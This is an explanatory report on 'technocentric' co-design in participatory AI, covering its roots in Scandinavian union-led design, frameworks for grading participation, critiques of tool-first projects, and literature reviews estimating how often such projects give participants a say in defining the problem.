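# Technocentric co-design: why participatory AI projects often start from a tool instead of a community's needs

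## What is participatory design, and how did it reach AI?

In participatory AI, people affected by an AI system take part in decisions about its design, use or oversight. For instance, patients may help design a diagnostic tool, or tenants may help a city decide how an algorithm should rank housing applications. Researchers, companies and public bodies have taken up the idea since the late 2010s. Critics object that many of these projects choose an AI tool first and ask people only how it should look or behave. A hospital that has already bought software to predict which patients will deteriorate might invite its nurses to redesign the alerts without ever asking them whether the ward needs software or more nurses. This is technocentric co-design, or tool-first co-design, which is joint design work that starts from the wish to build a tool around an available technical capability.

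Many of the methods in these projects, including workshops and paper prototypes, come from participatory design. Scandinavian trade unions and researchers started it in the 1970s to give the people who would live with a technology a say in decisions about it. They soon ran into a similar problem, because some employers invited workers into the discussion only after choosing the system.

### Unions, researchers and UTOPIA

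In 1970 the Norwegian Iron and Metal Workers' Union decided to start its own research into the computer systems that employers used to plan and control work. As the researcher Pelle Ehn recounts in *Scandinavian Design*, the first plan was conventional, with researchers investigating and local unions at four workplaces serving as reference groups. The union members found that they could not use the results in their daily work, so local unions began choosing topics from problems on their own shop floors, and the researchers supported them. The best-known outcome was a set of "data agreements", a local one in 1974 and a national one in 1975, that required managers to inform shop stewards about computer systems before putting decisions into effect. The name "participatory design" came only later, as Stewart-Halevy notes in *News from Nowhere*.

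DEMOS, a Swedish project that began in 1975, encountered tool-first participation when the state railways wanted to bring a planning system, ISA-KLAR, into a locomotive repair shop in Örebro. The system would split each repair into timed steps as small as crawling into position and removing a cotter pin. Management put at least one union representative on every project group, but Ehn judges their chances of influencing the design "more or less illusory". Managers and consultants kept talking about technical details, and how the shop should plan its work never reached the agenda. The union therefore set up its own investigation. At first it wanted the DEMOS researchers only to check the timings, but in discussion the union and the researchers concluded that the threat to skilled work mattered far more. The union demanded a halt until it had an agreement on the system's design and use, and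 management officially accepted. Repair workers then drew up a scheme in which teams planned their own work without ISA-KLAR. Seats on the project groups had not been enough to change the agenda in Örebro; it changed because the workers had an independent organisation with the standing to bargain.

Sweden's codetermination law, in force from 1977, strengthened that standing by obliging employers to negotiate before major changes in production, but it left the final decision with the employer when talks failed. Unions were also repeatedly limited by the technology on sale. Lundin (2005), in *Designing Democracy*, quotes a 1980 research programme that described existing production technology as "an insurmountable barrier" to union demands for good work. The programme proposed that unions develop alternatives themselves.

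The result was UTOPIA, a Scandinavian acronym for training, technology and products from a quality-of-work perspective. The Nordic Graphic Workers' Union initiated the project, which ran from 1981 to the mid-1980s. The Swedish Centre for Working Life, a research institute funded by a wage tax on employers, provided most of the money. Newspapers were moving page layout and image processing onto computers, and employers saw a chance to replace skilled workers with cheaper ones. The union wanted computer tools that would require a typographer's skill and make good use of it.

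The UTOPIA researchers began with interviews and diagrams of information flows, but found that they could barely communicate with the graphic workers this way. Communication improved when the group built mock-ups with a cardboard laser printer, a wooden mouse, and projected slides in place of a screen. A typographer could now simulate laying out a page and show the researchers where the design went wrong. *Co-operative Design*, by Bødker, Ehn and colleagues, who all worked on UTOPIA, lists the project's results, including a specification for a text-and-image system that a Swedish manufacturer was developing and a study of a pilot installation at the newspaper *Aftonbladet*. In 1983 the project also published guidelines on what workers should require of new technology, which unions used in bargaining.

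The manufacturer ran short of capital and sold the rights before the system was ready for the market, so the project's methods lasted longer than its product. Lundin cites a 1990 observation that Swedish graphic workers had kept their occupations far more often than those in English-speaking countries, though strong unions and favourable laws could explain the difference without UTOPIA.

The design historian Maria Göransdotter (2024) points out that UTOPIA's tools for experts also kept unskilled workers out of the trade, and that nobody in the project questioned industrial growth. The union also took up a technology that was already on its way, asking what kind of computer newspapers should have. Starting near a technology did not make UTOPIA tool-first in the critics' sense, because the people whose jobs were at stake had chosen the aim and had researchers on their side. Ehn thought the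 conditions "really utopian", since workers, union staff and scientists seldom get the resources to design together for years, even in Scandinavia.

### What may participants decide?

Participatory design became less political as its methods spread. Looking back in 2000, Bødker and colleagues admitted: "We have become more of designers than of politicians." Large American companies had meanwhile adopted participatory design for office products, mainly to raise quality and cut costs, according to *Power to the People?* (Birhane, Isaac and colleagues, 2022). The label "participatory" is therefore a poor guide to how much power people have in a project. It is more useful to ask what is on the table for participants to influence, a question from *The Participatory Turn in AI Design* (Delgado, Madaio and colleagues, 2023), which includes a review of 80 papers.

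Suppose a clinic has trouble with missed appointments. In user-centred design, designers ask patients about their needs and have them try out a reminder app, but the designers decide what to build. In co-design, patients and designers develop the app together, usually with a specific product in view and without an explicit political aim. In participatory design, patients and receptionists would also have a say in how booking, staffing and software fit together, and designers would treat conflicts of interest between these groups and management as part of the job. Participatory action research need not involve a product. Patients would help choose the research question, carry out the study and interpret the results, and they might find that the bus from the nearest estate arrives ten minutes after the clinic's first appointments. Practitioners mix these traditions freely, and plenty of work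 called participatory design is closer to testing an app.

### Arnstein's ladder and the four modes

The standard way of grading participation comes from American city planning. Sherry Arnstein had advised the US housing department on citizen participation in Model Cities, a federal programme for renewing poor neighbourhoods. *A Ladder of Citizen Participation* (Arnstein, 1969) defined participation as a redistribution of power and ranked it on eight rungs.

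The two lowest rungs, manipulation and therapy, are "non-participation", in which officials hold meetings to win people over or correct their attitudes. Informing, consultation and placation are "tokenism". People hear about the plan, give opinions or advise from a committee seat, but officials keep the right to decide. The top three rungs are degrees of citizen power. In a partnership, citizens and officials share decisions under rules that neither side can change alone. With delegated power, citizens have more say than officials over a particular plan, and with citizen control, they run the programme.

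In New Haven, officials drafted a grant proposal and then called a meeting of 300 residents, where they asked for a show of hands on each component, such as a health clinic. An observer compared this to asking who favours motherhood. Officials in Philadelphia also wrote their application, which ran to more than 400 pages, without consulting residents. After a community spokesman threatened a protest, residents got a couple of weeks to review it, and they rewrote the section on participation. They gained five of the eleven seats on the policy committee, more than $20,000 a month for an organisation with its own planners, and the right to hold back any plan from the city council until the two sides had settled their differences. Arnstein classes this arrangement as partnership.

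She acknowledged that her ladder was simplified. Neither citizens nor officials form a single bloc, and a realistic ladder might have 150 rungs. In one of her cases, planners in Denver assumed that poor residents needed consumer education because local shopkeepers overcharged them. Residents replied that the same shopkeepers gave credit and cashed welfare cheques, and the two sides agreed to create credit institutions instead. This was only consultation, the fourth rung, yet it changed the definition of the problem. A committee with a veto over the colour of a building would stand higher on the ladder but decide much less. How much power people have is separate from which questions they have power over, and the dispute about tool-first projects is largely about the second.

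Delgado and colleagues keep the two apart. They combine questions about a project's purpose, scope, participants and methods with four modes of participation:

- **Consult:** people state preferences and the team uses them as it sees fit. In one project on allocating resources, participants compared options in pairs so that a model could learn their preferences. By the end of the exercise many had changed their priorities.
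- **Include:** people discuss options that someone else has drawn up. The public forums that Meta ran with Stanford University fit here. In the account of Young (2025), in *Participatory AI?*, thousands of participants considered such questions as whether users should have romantic relationships with chatbots.
- **Collaborate:** people help to create the options. A group of Danish high-school teachers, for instance, designed AI tools and classroom activities together with researchers.
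- **Own:** people shape the process as well as its outcome. African researchers in language technology have formed collectives to design and evaluate systems for their own communities' needs, which comes close.

The modes describe projects without ranking them by merit. Delgado and colleagues say that ownership is not necessarily the right goal everywhere. But they also reject the common defence that any participation is better than none, because token participation can displace meaningful participation.

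### Where participation can enter an AI project

An AI project has roughly five stages, which overlap and repeat. The table returns to the example of the clinic, which now plans to predict which patients will miss their appointments.

| Stage | What the team does | What participants could decide |
|---|---|---|
| Problem formulation | Chooses a problem and turns it into something a model can predict or generate | Whether missed appointments are the real trouble, and whether predicting them would help |
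| Data | Gathers, selects and labels the records from which the model learns | Which records the clinic may use, and whether a late arrival counts as a missed appointment |
| Model | Selects the inputs, the objective that training optimises, and the score above which the clinic acts | Whether to leave out home addresses, and which kind of mistake is worse |
| Deployment | Designs the interface and fits the system into daily work | Whether a high score leads to a phone call, a free taxi or a double booking |
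| Monitoring | Tracks errors and complaints, then corrects or retires the system | What counts as failure, and when to switch the system off |

Patients who join at deployment can still argue for offering a taxi instead of double-booking an appointment, which matters a good deal to the patients who would have shared the slot. But by then the clinic has decided to predict patients' behaviour, and it may not plan to discuss its opening hours.

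AI researchers came to participation late. Birhane and colleagues explain that early AI was a speculative, largely academic field, and that it missed the waves of participation that reached personal computing and other software. This changed when AI moved from hand-written rules to learning from data, which required human contributions on a huge scale. More than 49,000 online workers in 167 countries checked images for ImageNet, a collection of roughly 14 million labelled pictures, but they had no say in decisions about the AI they helped build. Calls for participatory methods came instead from researchers who had documented harms from machine learning in criminal justice, healthcare and hiring, some of which could not be fixed by adjusting an algorithm, and from civil society groups and regulators. In 2022 Birhane and colleagues described a "participatory turn" in which some people wanted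 participation to refine systems and others wanted it to strengthen communities.

### The Scandinavian approach in 2025

Researchers at Aarhus University in Denmark, one of UTOPIA's original homes, have since tried to return the tradition to its roots. In *Participatory AI*, Elmqvist, Hoggan and colleagues (2025), who include the UTOPIA veteran Susanne Bødker, see generative AI doing to intellectual work what earlier automation did to the skilled trades. They carry over five principles: designers and users should learn from each other, explore several possible futures, study a new system alongside the tools people already have, strengthen groups as well as individuals, and treat design as a matter of democracy.

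The team applies these principles to four difficulties that set AI apart from ordinary software. Developers shape a model's behaviour indirectly, through data and feedback, so outsiders find it hard to contest. Information flows through many devices and services that users cannot trace. Outputs vary unpredictably, so people have to keep negotiating what counts as acceptable. Someone must also decide how much of a task to hand over to the AI. Elmqvist and colleagues acknowledge at the outset that no community process could raise enough money to train a foundation model, a general-purpose model that supports many applications, so they focus on systems that others build on top of these models.

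In the project with Danish literature teachers, pupils were already using chatbots, and many teachers felt that their subject was changing beyond their control. Over several months, teachers and researchers developed tools that let a class label the sentiment of sentences in Hans Christian Andersen's fairy tales, train a model on the labels, test it and try again. Knowledge of literature therefore shapes the model directly. The work takes time that schools rarely have, and the community of teachers has not yet grown beyond the pilot school. Elmqvist and colleagues chose this and four other cases from their own research to illustrate the framework, so the cases show that such work is possible but not how often it succeeds.

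The teachers had far more say than people who only comment on an interface, but the aim was to let them set the terms on which AI entered their subject, so it assumed that AI would enter. The wider framework tends toward a similar assumption, even though one of its principles is to explore alternative futures. An early plan combined the principles with a life cycle that ran from a system's inception to its retirement, the two points at which a community could most plainly decide against it. The team dropped the life cycle in August 2025 because it seemed to add little to the four difficulties. The difficulties leave room to ask when people should delegate a task to AI, but each starts from a system that somebody intends to build.

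## What does it mean to say that co-design starts from a tool?

The criticism takes its name from *Expansive Participatory AI* (Chang and Dudy, 2022), a short paper about designing AI with teenagers. The paper calls a participatory process "technocentric" when the force behind it is "a need to develop a tool supported through an emergent capability of AI". Suppose that language models have just become good at commenting on essays, and a university team wants to turn this ability into a product for schools. The team recruits pupils and teachers and gives them real influence over the product. The process is still technocentric, because the team came to the school only to build a product around the model's new ability.

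Whether co-design starts from a tool depends on the purpose that organises the work, not on how many people take part or how good the result is. A project can involve AI without starting from it. Chang and Dudy want designers to treat AI as a means to an end, and in their own workshop they asked high-school pupils what role AI had, "if at all", in the way they would ideally work together.

Chang and Dudy add that researchers usually know far more than participants about the technology, which reinforces the tool's priority. They also argue that a new tool may meet a real need but leave in place the institutional habits that produced that need, such as grades and fixed class periods, which look natural because everyone grew up with them. A project could therefore avoid starting from a tool and still be open to their criticism. For example, pupils might ask for help revising for exams, and get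 it, without anybody asking why the school ranks them.

### The evidence behind the label

Chang and Dudy write that past work has shown "many" existing participatory AI processes to be technocentric. They cite one source for this, *Participatory Problem Formulation for Fairer Machine Learning Through Community Based System Dynamics* by Martin, Prabhakaran and colleagues (2020). It is about problem formulation, the first stage of an AI project, where Martin and colleagues see two common mistakes. Teams reduce a changing society to the static data that machine-learning tools can handle, and the product managers, analysts and engineers who make the decisions often lack experience of the lives they will affect. Martin and colleagues mention choosing a tool first only in a parenthesis within this argument, describing machine-learning tools as "often the pre-chosen intervention method".

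They give no figures for the remark and survey no participatory projects. They complain that affected communities are usually absent from problem formulation, and most of the paper proposes a method for including them. Several of the authors worked at Google or its sister company DeepMind, so they were well placed to notice how machine learning projects begin. But their observation is about machine learning in general, so it doesn't show how often participatory projects have already settled on a tool when they invite people in.

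The other citations do not fill the gap. On unequal knowledge, Chang and Dudy cite two papers. *The Priority of the Epistemic* (Scheall and Crutchfield, 2020) is a philosophical argument that people seldom count an action as an option if they know too little about it. In *Getting Ourselves Together* (2021), Pierre, Crooks and colleagues look back critically on two of their own data projects, neither of which aimed to build AI. For the conclusion that co-design brings in more people without giving them much power to imagine different futures, Chang and Dudy rely on Birhane and colleagues, who drew on history and three case studies. One case study, a programme of activities for documenting datasets, fits the criticism well because participants received fixed roles and clear tasks and had little room to negotiate what the AI was for. The other two were language projects in which the speakers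 set the aims.

The label therefore came before systematic evidence, though there was some partial evidence that Chang and Dudy did not cite. For *Stakeholder Participation in AI* (2021), Delgado, Yang and colleagues analysed 56 publications on participatory AI and interviewed 12 people who had written at least one of them. Several interviewees in the public sector said that legislation had required the use of risk assessment tools, which left "only how - not whether" to deploy AI open to discussion. These interviews show that some projects begin with the tool already fixed, at least where a law demands it, but not how common this is. The larger review by Delgado and colleagues appeared in 2023, a year after the label. In 2022, the word "many" may still have been accurate, but it rested mainly on the judgement of people who had worked in the field.

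### Technocentrism and the solutionism trap

The word "technocentric" goes back to the 1980s and Seymour Papert, a mathematician at MIT who had helped create LOGO, a programming language for children. In 1984 the magazine *Psychology Today* reported that researchers had found no benefit from learning LOGO on two tests of planning. In *Computer Criticism vs. Technocentric Thinking*, Papert (1987) objected to the way people interpreted such results. He thought that asking whether LOGO works treats it like a drug that acts on a child, when the outcome depends on what teachers and pupils do with it. He compared the question to "Does wood produce good houses?", where the answer depends on the carpenter.

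In *A Critique of Technocentrism in Thinking About the School of the Future*, Papert (1990) defined technocentrism as "the fallacy of referring all questions to the technology". He modelled the word on "egocentrism", the psychologist Jean Piaget's term for a young child's difficulty in understanding anything independently of the self. People commit the fallacy when they blame computers for making children lazy, and also when they expect computers to make children creative.

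This is a different criticism from saying that a project chose its tool first. Papert's own group did that at the Hennigan School in Boston, where it installed about one computer for every three pupils. For six months it aimed to have every child use one for at least an hour a day "with no other goal than mastery", and it observed how the computers became part of school life. When a teacher then asked each child to draw a single bone on the screen, the children insisted on drawing whole skeletons, and one group of four divided the work. By Chang and Dudy's standard, the project would probably count as starting from a tool. Papert would have denied that it was technocentric, because he wanted to know what teachers and children would do with the computers. Chang and Dudy do not cite him, and they use the word more narrowly than he did.

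A more closely related idea is the "solutionism trap". *Fairness and Abstraction in Sociotechnical Systems* (Selbst, boyd and colleagues, 2019) describes it as one of five traps found in research on fair machine learning. Researchers fall into it when they fail to consider that the best response to a problem may not involve technology. The paper connects the trap with the philosopher Abraham Kaplan's 1964 "law of the instrument", which says that everything looks like a nail to a person with a hammer, and with the writer Evgeny Morozov's 2013 attack on technological solutionism.

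Their running example is software that scores defendants on how likely they are to miss a court hearing. Suppose a team starts with an accurate model. The team notices that the model's errors fall more heavily on black defendants and adjusts it, then notices that judges follow the scores only some of the time and models the judges as well. Each step accounts for more of what happens in the courtroom and may improve the software. But when a team works outwards from the technology, "there is never an opportunity to evaluate whether the technology should be built".

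Selbst and colleagues would put that evaluation at the start. The team would compare the score with existing practice and with policies that might make it unnecessary, such as releasing people who face only non-violent charges. They also describe two situations in which further modelling won't help. In the first, people disagree politically about what fairness means or keep changing their minds about it. In the second, the situation is too complex to model. If the law already requires the tool, as with sentencing in Pennsylvania, they allow designers to go straight to the other four traps.

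Inviting participants does not by itself get a team out of the trap. Defendants who join while the team is adjusting its scores can improve the adjustment, just as the nurses in the earlier example could improve the alerts. Co-design can also start from a tool without solutionism. If the hospital's managers had seriously compared the software with hiring more nurses and chosen it for good reasons, they would have avoided solutionism, but the co-design would still have started from a tool for the nurses, who came in afterwards.

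Gautam (2024), in *Reconfiguring Participatory Design to Resist AI Realism*, extends the criticism from single teams to the prevailing opinion around them. Gautam uses "AI realism", adapted from Mark Fisher's "capitalist realism", to mean the belief that AI is inevitable. Where this belief is common, projects take AI as given and ask participants for small improvements. Participants may share the belief, so if nobody in a workshop proposes doing without AI, that is weak evidence that the group has considered the alternatives and rejected them.

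### Why sincere projects can be tool-first

Critics often mention tool-first design together with participation-washing, which means using participation to make a project look legitimate while giving participants little or no influence. In *Participation Is not a Design Fix for Machine Learning*, Sloane, Moss and colleagues (2022) warn machine-learning researchers against participation-washing and distinguish three kinds of participation.

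Participation as work is the labour that people contribute to AI systems, often without knowing it. Examples include photographers whose pictures ended up in ImageNet and people who identify traffic lights to get past a website's security check. Sloane and colleagues want developers to ask for consent, let people opt out and pay those who take part.

Participation as consultation consists of short episodes such as workshops, and is most common in architecture, city planning, large foundations and companies. When a city requires workshops before it will approve a building, experts may hold them only to meet the requirement and ignore what they hear. As a remedy, Sloane and colleagues propose designing each consultation for its setting, so that it gathers the right information from the right people.

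Participation as justice means a long partnership that tackles the structural causes of harm. It can include resistance, as when tenants in Brooklyn fought their landlord's plan to install facial recognition. Sloane and colleagues say these partnerships should be genuine and lasting, and doubt that companies can manage this while their profits depend on extracting data.

A tool can come first in all three types. Image labellers work on systems that other people chose. A consultation might concern the colour of a button or a city's transport policy. Even a fair partnership of many years may exist to build a language model that the researchers proposed. The typology describes how developers treat people, and a team can treat people well within a plan that those people had no part in making.

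Tool-first design and participation-washing overlap. Birhane and colleagues count co-opting people's voices for predetermined aims as participation-washing, and a tool chosen in advance is one such aim. But a tool-first project can avoid participation-washing if it is honest about the influence it offers. For example, a company might invite pupils to help design the menus of its essay software, pay them and use their designs. A town council that holds an open forum on local problems, publishes photographs of it and ignores what people said is participation-washing, even though it has no tool to promote.

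One project that Pierre and colleagues describe shows how a sincere effort can begin in the wrong place. In 2014, after a police officer killed Michael Brown in Ferguson, Missouri, news outlets reported that the United States had no trusted official count of people killed by police. Four of the researchers, then at the University of California, Los Angeles, thought researchers could help with this problem. They gathered federal, state and county records and found them late and incomplete. When they invited the public to help make sense of the records, more than 50 people came.

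Local groups were already collecting their own accounts of police violence door to door. Two of the groups at the workshop wanted to abolish the structures behind the violence, not improve police data, and in their experience data-driven reform only entrenched those structures. Pierre and colleagues call the project "an honest attempt", but admit that their training had led them to see a design problem that official data and enough input from the right people could solve. They never explicitly asked the groups what help they wanted. The project contributed to the researchers' publications, grants and careers, while the organisers who had educated them gained little.

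The project involved no AI, and the solution the researchers brought was data, but events still happened in the order that Chang and Dudy criticise. The participants changed the researchers' minds only after the researchers had decided what the project was about.

### Four tests

Chang and Dudy give a definition but no procedure for applying it. The four tests below are this report's own. They cover the order in which decisions are made and who has the power to change them, but not the quality of the resulting tool.

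1. Did the organisers name AI before they approached participants? The answer usually lies in a grant application, a contract or an invitation. For city governments, *The urban right to AI* (2026) recommends extending participation to commissioning and procurement, because a city that asks only for feedback after deployment has already bought the system.
2. Could participants change the problem? It is not enough for organisers to write down a complaint and then declare it out of scope. Somebody should be able to point to a difference between the problem at the start and the problem the project went on to address.
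3. Could the project end without AI? The organisers need permission to stop or to do something else, and money that they can spend on it.
4. Who had the final say? Delgado and colleagues found in 2021 that the owners of participatory projects usually decided who counted as a stakeholder, what role each person played and whether the group had to agree. An owner who can overrule the participants can also take back any freedom that the project seemed to give them.

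Two invented projects show how the tests work. Both take place in a secondary school where pupils hand in too little written work. In the tutor project, a university team has a language model that comments on essays, and a grant to turn it into a writing tutor. The team pays twenty pupils and four teachers to attend six workshops. In the homework project, the school's council of pupils, parents and teachers asks a researcher to help it find out why so much work arrives late. The council has a small budget to spend as it likes.

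| Test | Tutor project | Homework project |
|---|---|---|
| Did the organisers name AI first? | Yes. The grant application and the invitation both describe an AI tutor. | No. The invitation mentions only late homework. |
| Could participants change the problem? | No. Pupils explain that three departments set essays for the same Monday, and the team notes that this is out of scope. | Yes. The same complaint leads the council to examine deadlines, and then the three weeks that pupils wait for comments. |
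| Could the project end without AI? | No. The grant requires a working prototype. | Yes. The council could spread out the deadlines, pay for extra marking hours and stop there. |
| Who had the final say? | The university team, although it accepts most suggestions, including hints in place of corrections. | The council, within limits that the head teacher explained at the start. |

Suppose the council spreads out the deadlines and also decides to try the university's language model for a term, for quick comments on first drafts. Both projects then end with the same software in the same school, but only the tutor project started from a tool. Its team did nothing dishonest, since it told the pupils what they would be designing, paid them and used their ideas, but the pupils could not make the project about the deadlines instead.

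The answers for real projects will often be mixed. In UTOPIA, the technology came first but the union chose the aim. Naming AI at the outset is therefore a warning sign but not conclusive. Whether a project could end without AI is the question closest to Chang and Dudy's definition, because a process that exists to produce a tool cannot finish without one. Asking who has the final say guards against the opposite error of trusting a process in which organisers open everything to discussion but a sponsor then picks the software.

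The answers can also differ between groups in the same project. If the parents on the school council had chosen a chatbot by themselves and then asked the pupils to give it a name and a personality, the project would have passed all four tests for the parents but started from a tool for the pupils.

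## How often do participatory AI projects start from a tool?

Nobody has measured how often participatory AI projects start from a tool. Four reviews come close by counting how often people take part in defining the problem, and their figures range from one in ten to more than two in three. The reviewers studied different kinds of work and counted different things, so the figures cannot simply be averaged.

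### Eighty papers on AI design

The lowest figure comes from Delgado and colleagues. They searched the ACM Digital Library, a large archive of computing research, and the proceedings of leading AI conferences for papers that combined terms such as "co-design" with terms such as "machine learning". They kept papers that described using participatory methods to design an AI system and excluded those that only called for participation or criticised it. Two of the researchers coded the remaining 80 papers and resolved their disagreements through discussion.

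All 80 projects let participants shape the user interface, for instance the way a system explained its outputs. Only 8 involved them in shaping the system's scope and purpose. Eight let them influence the type of model, its inputs, what its training optimises or the threshold at which it makes a decision. Just 3 kept community members involved throughout the project, and none let participants rule out AI. The nurses who redesign the alerts for software their hospital has already bought would fit this pattern.

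Participation was also usually brief. In 68 projects, researchers drew out people's preferences or values through interviews, surveys, role play and similar exercises. In 57 of these, they did so only once, mostly after the scope and purpose were settled or only to ask about the interface. Project leaders chose the participants in 74 of the 80 projects. In the other 6, participants came through relationships with community groups, which might have brought their own agendas. None of the 80 papers described an early discussion with participants about how the process should run or what their role should be.

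Some participants were not people the system would affect. Kearns and colleagues used trained actors as the patients for a health counselling chatbot. Luhtala and colleagues, who worked with the Finnish rescue services, asked workshop participants to consider the viewpoint of a customer or a rescue worker. Stand-ins can point out that a chatbot sounds cold, but they are unlikely to object that patients would rather have a longer appointment, because their own care is not at stake.

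These numbers are the best evidence for Chang and Dudy's claim that many participatory AI processes are technocentric, but they aren't a count of tool-first projects. If a charity for deaf people asks a university for better automatic captions, and the resulting paper reports only the workshops on font size, a coder will see people commenting on an interface, even though the charity chose the aim. The opposite error can also occur, because participants who help to set a system's "scope and purpose" may be choosing between three uses of a model that the team has already promised to its funder. The number of projects that started from a tool could therefore be higher or lower than the 72 outside the group of 8.

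*Power and Public Participation in AI* (Corbett, Denton and Erete, 2023) applies Arnstein's ladder to recent research and finds, like Delgado and colleagues, that most of the work informs or consults people rather than making them partners or giving them control. It also reports a similar difficulty in judging how much power participants had, because papers often describe their role vaguely. For example, "Residents helped to shape the project" could mean that residents chose the problem or only that they voted on a logo.

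### Reviews with higher figures

In *Participatory AI Justice in HCI*, Lupetti, Zaga and Cila (2026) reviewed human-computer interaction research on social justice. They searched for papers from January 2019 to July 2025 that used the phrase "participatory AI" and had both "design" and "justice" in the abstract, then screened the 202 results down to 26. Of these, 18 focused on defining the problem, 4 on deployment and monitoring, and 4 on the whole life cycle of a system.

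The 18 out of 26 is not clear evidence of a reversal from 8 out of 80, because Lupetti and colleagues coded each paper by when participation "unfolds or should unfold". A paper that argues for involving people early therefore counts the same as a project that did so. For example, the 18 include a paper in which Edenberg and Wood argue for tackling bias in generative AI at its early stages. Five of the 18 also appear in the review's list of theoretical and methodological work.

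Some of the other 13 projects asked searching questions about people's lives but already had a technology in mind. Asha and colleagues drew on their own experience to examine the difficulties that women in the Global South face on public transport, with the aim of informing the design of autonomous vehicles. Jääskeläinen and colleagues invited artists to imagine an AI tool for their own creative work and then discuss it critically. The artists could decide what their tool would do and could dislike the result, but the exercise still began with an AI tool. Both projects reasonably count as work on problem definition because they explored what people need before anyone built anything, but neither provides evidence that people decided whether AI was the right response.

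Lupetti and colleagues also found that participants rarely came from community-led organisations. Their main exception is a San Diego project by Whitney and colleagues, where residents had organised to demand a role in designing and overseeing the city's smart streetlights. One of the researchers sat on the steering committee of the residents' coalition. At a "Slightly Dystopian" hackathon, the group made mock-ups of things the city could do with the streetlight data. The coalition cared less about the ideas in the mock-ups than about using them to show other residents what was wrong with how public data was being used. As with the locomotive repair shop in Örebro, the technology was there first, but people had their own organisation, unlike most individuals who answer a researcher's invitation, and could use the design work to challenge the technology.

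The largest collection is an online atlas of 131 projects by Mushkani (2026), in *Voices in the Loop*. It builds on the 95 projects that Magana Arango and Shilton, in *Frameworks, Methods and Shared Tasks*, had gathered from around the world, and adds further cases from research and practice. Mushkani recorded every stage at which a project documented participation, so one project can appear several times:

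| Stage | Projects with documented participation (of 131) |
|---|---|
| Problem formulation | 85 |
| Governance | 72 |
| Evaluation | 57 |
| Data collection | 37 |
| Deployment | 33 |
| Design | 24 |
| Model training | 16 |
| Model development | 9 |

The bottom of the table matches Delgado and colleagues' findings, but the top row does not. Participants had a say in model development in 7% of the atlas's projects and some influence on the model in 10% of the 80 papers. The samples are very different, so their agreement makes it fairly safe to conclude that participants seldom influence the model itself.

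Part of it comes from the atlas's entry requirements. A project had to include an AI system and a documented way for affected people, their representatives or frontline staff to influence decisions. User testing without such influence did not qualify, so many projects that asked people once about an interface might have been excluded. Mushkani also deliberately looked for projects concerned with governance, including public registers where cities such as Amsterdam and Helsinki describe the algorithms they use and accept feedback. A resident who complains through a register takes part in governance, but only after the city has adopted the system. Mushkani warns that the counts describe the collection and are not estimates of how common each kind of participation is. Only 70 of the 131 records are core cases, and the rest are marked for caution or further review.

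*RelAItionship Building* (Kim, Balloli and colleagues, 2025) studied how 37 projects recruited their participants. People entered at problem formulation in 8 projects, during work on the dataset in 10, during the design and training of the model in 5, at deployment and monitoring in 11, and at every stage in 11. Some projects appear in more than one group, so between 11 and 19 of the 37 gave people a part in formulating the problem.

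Kim and colleagues chose projects for variety and stopped looking when they found no new ways of recruiting participants. They took some projects from earlier reviews, including Delgado and colleagues', so their sample is not independent of those reviews. They also sampled broadly enough to count the people who checked ImageNet's images as participants.

Kim and colleagues found that researchers started the recruitment in 24 projects and participants in only 5. In most of the others, the two roles blurred or the papers left the matter unclear. The person who makes first contact often decides what the conversation will be about, though not always. A charity can contact a university with only a problem, or with a request for a chatbot. Recruitment started by participants may also leave out the people with the most at stake. Kim and colleagues credit participants with starting the recruitment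 in a hospital project by Sendak and colleagues, but the project left out patients because the tool was for healthcare workers.

### Why the figures differ

| Review | Sample | What counts as an early say | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delgado and colleagues | 80 papers that describe the participatory design of an AI system | Participants were involved to shape its scope and purpose | 8 (10%) |
| Kim and colleagues | 37 projects chosen for their varied recruitment | Participants entered at problem formulation, or at every stage | 11 to 19 (30% to 51%) |
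| Mushkani | 131 AI projects with documented influence | Documents place participation at problem formulation | 85 (65%) |
| Lupetti and colleagues | 26 papers on AI, design and justice | Participation happens, or should happen, when the problem is defined | 18 (69%) |

The rules for inclusion explain a good deal of the difference between the reviews. Delgado and colleagues cite Sloane and colleagues' essay on participation-washing as an example of work they excluded, while Lupetti and colleagues count it among their 26 papers. A search for "justice" also favours researchers who already worry about who sets the agenda, and they probably pay some attention to the early stages.

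All four teams also relied largely on what researchers and organisations wrote about their own work. Mushkani notes that projects are easier to find when they have communications staff or must report to a funder, and both are reasons to describe participation generously. Modest wording can also hide participants' influence, as in the captions example. Without the invitations, the minutes and the participants' own accounts, a coder can't tell whether a description overstates or understates that influence.

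Practice may also have changed, with newer projects involving people earlier. Delgado and colleagues published in October 2023, whereas 11 of the papers that Lupetti and colleagues reviewed date from 2024 or 2025. In Mushkani's atlas, 96 of the 131 projects began in 2021 or later. But the definitions also differ between studies, so comparing them cannot show whether practice changed. Testing that would require applying Delgado and colleagues' coding scheme to papers published since 2023.

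A larger problem is that people can discuss an issue without getting to decide whether AI is the answer. Imagine that a council asks tenants about damp in their flats. The tenants explain that reports get lost between two departments and that the worst cases wait longest. The council's technical partner then builds a model that ranks the reports by urgency. The tenants took part in problem formulation, and their account changed what the model does, but nobody asked them whether the council should merge the two departments or hire another inspector. This project could count as early participation in all four reviews, even the strict one, because the tenants helped shape the system's scope and purpose, although they had no power to reject it.

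Only Delgado and colleagues report separately on whether participants could reject AI, and their answer is that none could.

### The projects that are missing

Delgado and colleagues explain that zero by saying that the projects "were defined as 'AI projects' in the first place". Their search required an AI system, so it would have excluded a process in which residents considered an algorithm and chose a new bus timetable instead. Lupetti and colleagues likewise dropped papers that turned out not to concern AI systems, and Mushkani required an identifiable AI component. None of these samples can contain a process that ended without an AI system to describe.

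But participants who had a real chance to refuse AI might still have chosen it, and their project would then belong in the sample. Delgado and colleagues found no such case among 80 papers, which is some evidence that participants in published design work rarely have that option. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because they seem to have treated the label "AI project" as settling whether participants could refuse, and an author whose participants were happy to go ahead might not think to mention that they could have stopped.

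This selection can strongly distort a rate, as a hypothetical example shows. Suppose 100 teams begin working with communities on local problems. Forty arrive with an AI tool and build it. The other 60 arrive with an open question, and 15 of their communities choose AI while 45 choose something else, such as more staff. A reviewer who searches for AI projects will find 55, of which 40 (73%) started from a tool. That figure is correct for the AI projects, but only 40% of all the teams started that way. The reviewer would also miss the 45 cases in which an open start made the most visible difference.

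Refusals have the opposite effect, because projects that communities turn down are missing from the count. Suppose half of the communities that were offered a tool had declined. The reviewer would then find 20 tool-first projects and the same 15 others, so the tool-first share would fall to 57% even though the teams had behaved as before. Kim and colleagues found that researchers tend to write up successful recruitment and leave out the failures. One of their interviewees described a colleague who emailed dozens of local nonprofits without starting a single collaboration. Such organisations may be too busy to reply, distrust universities or have no use for the offer, and nobody can tell which without records.

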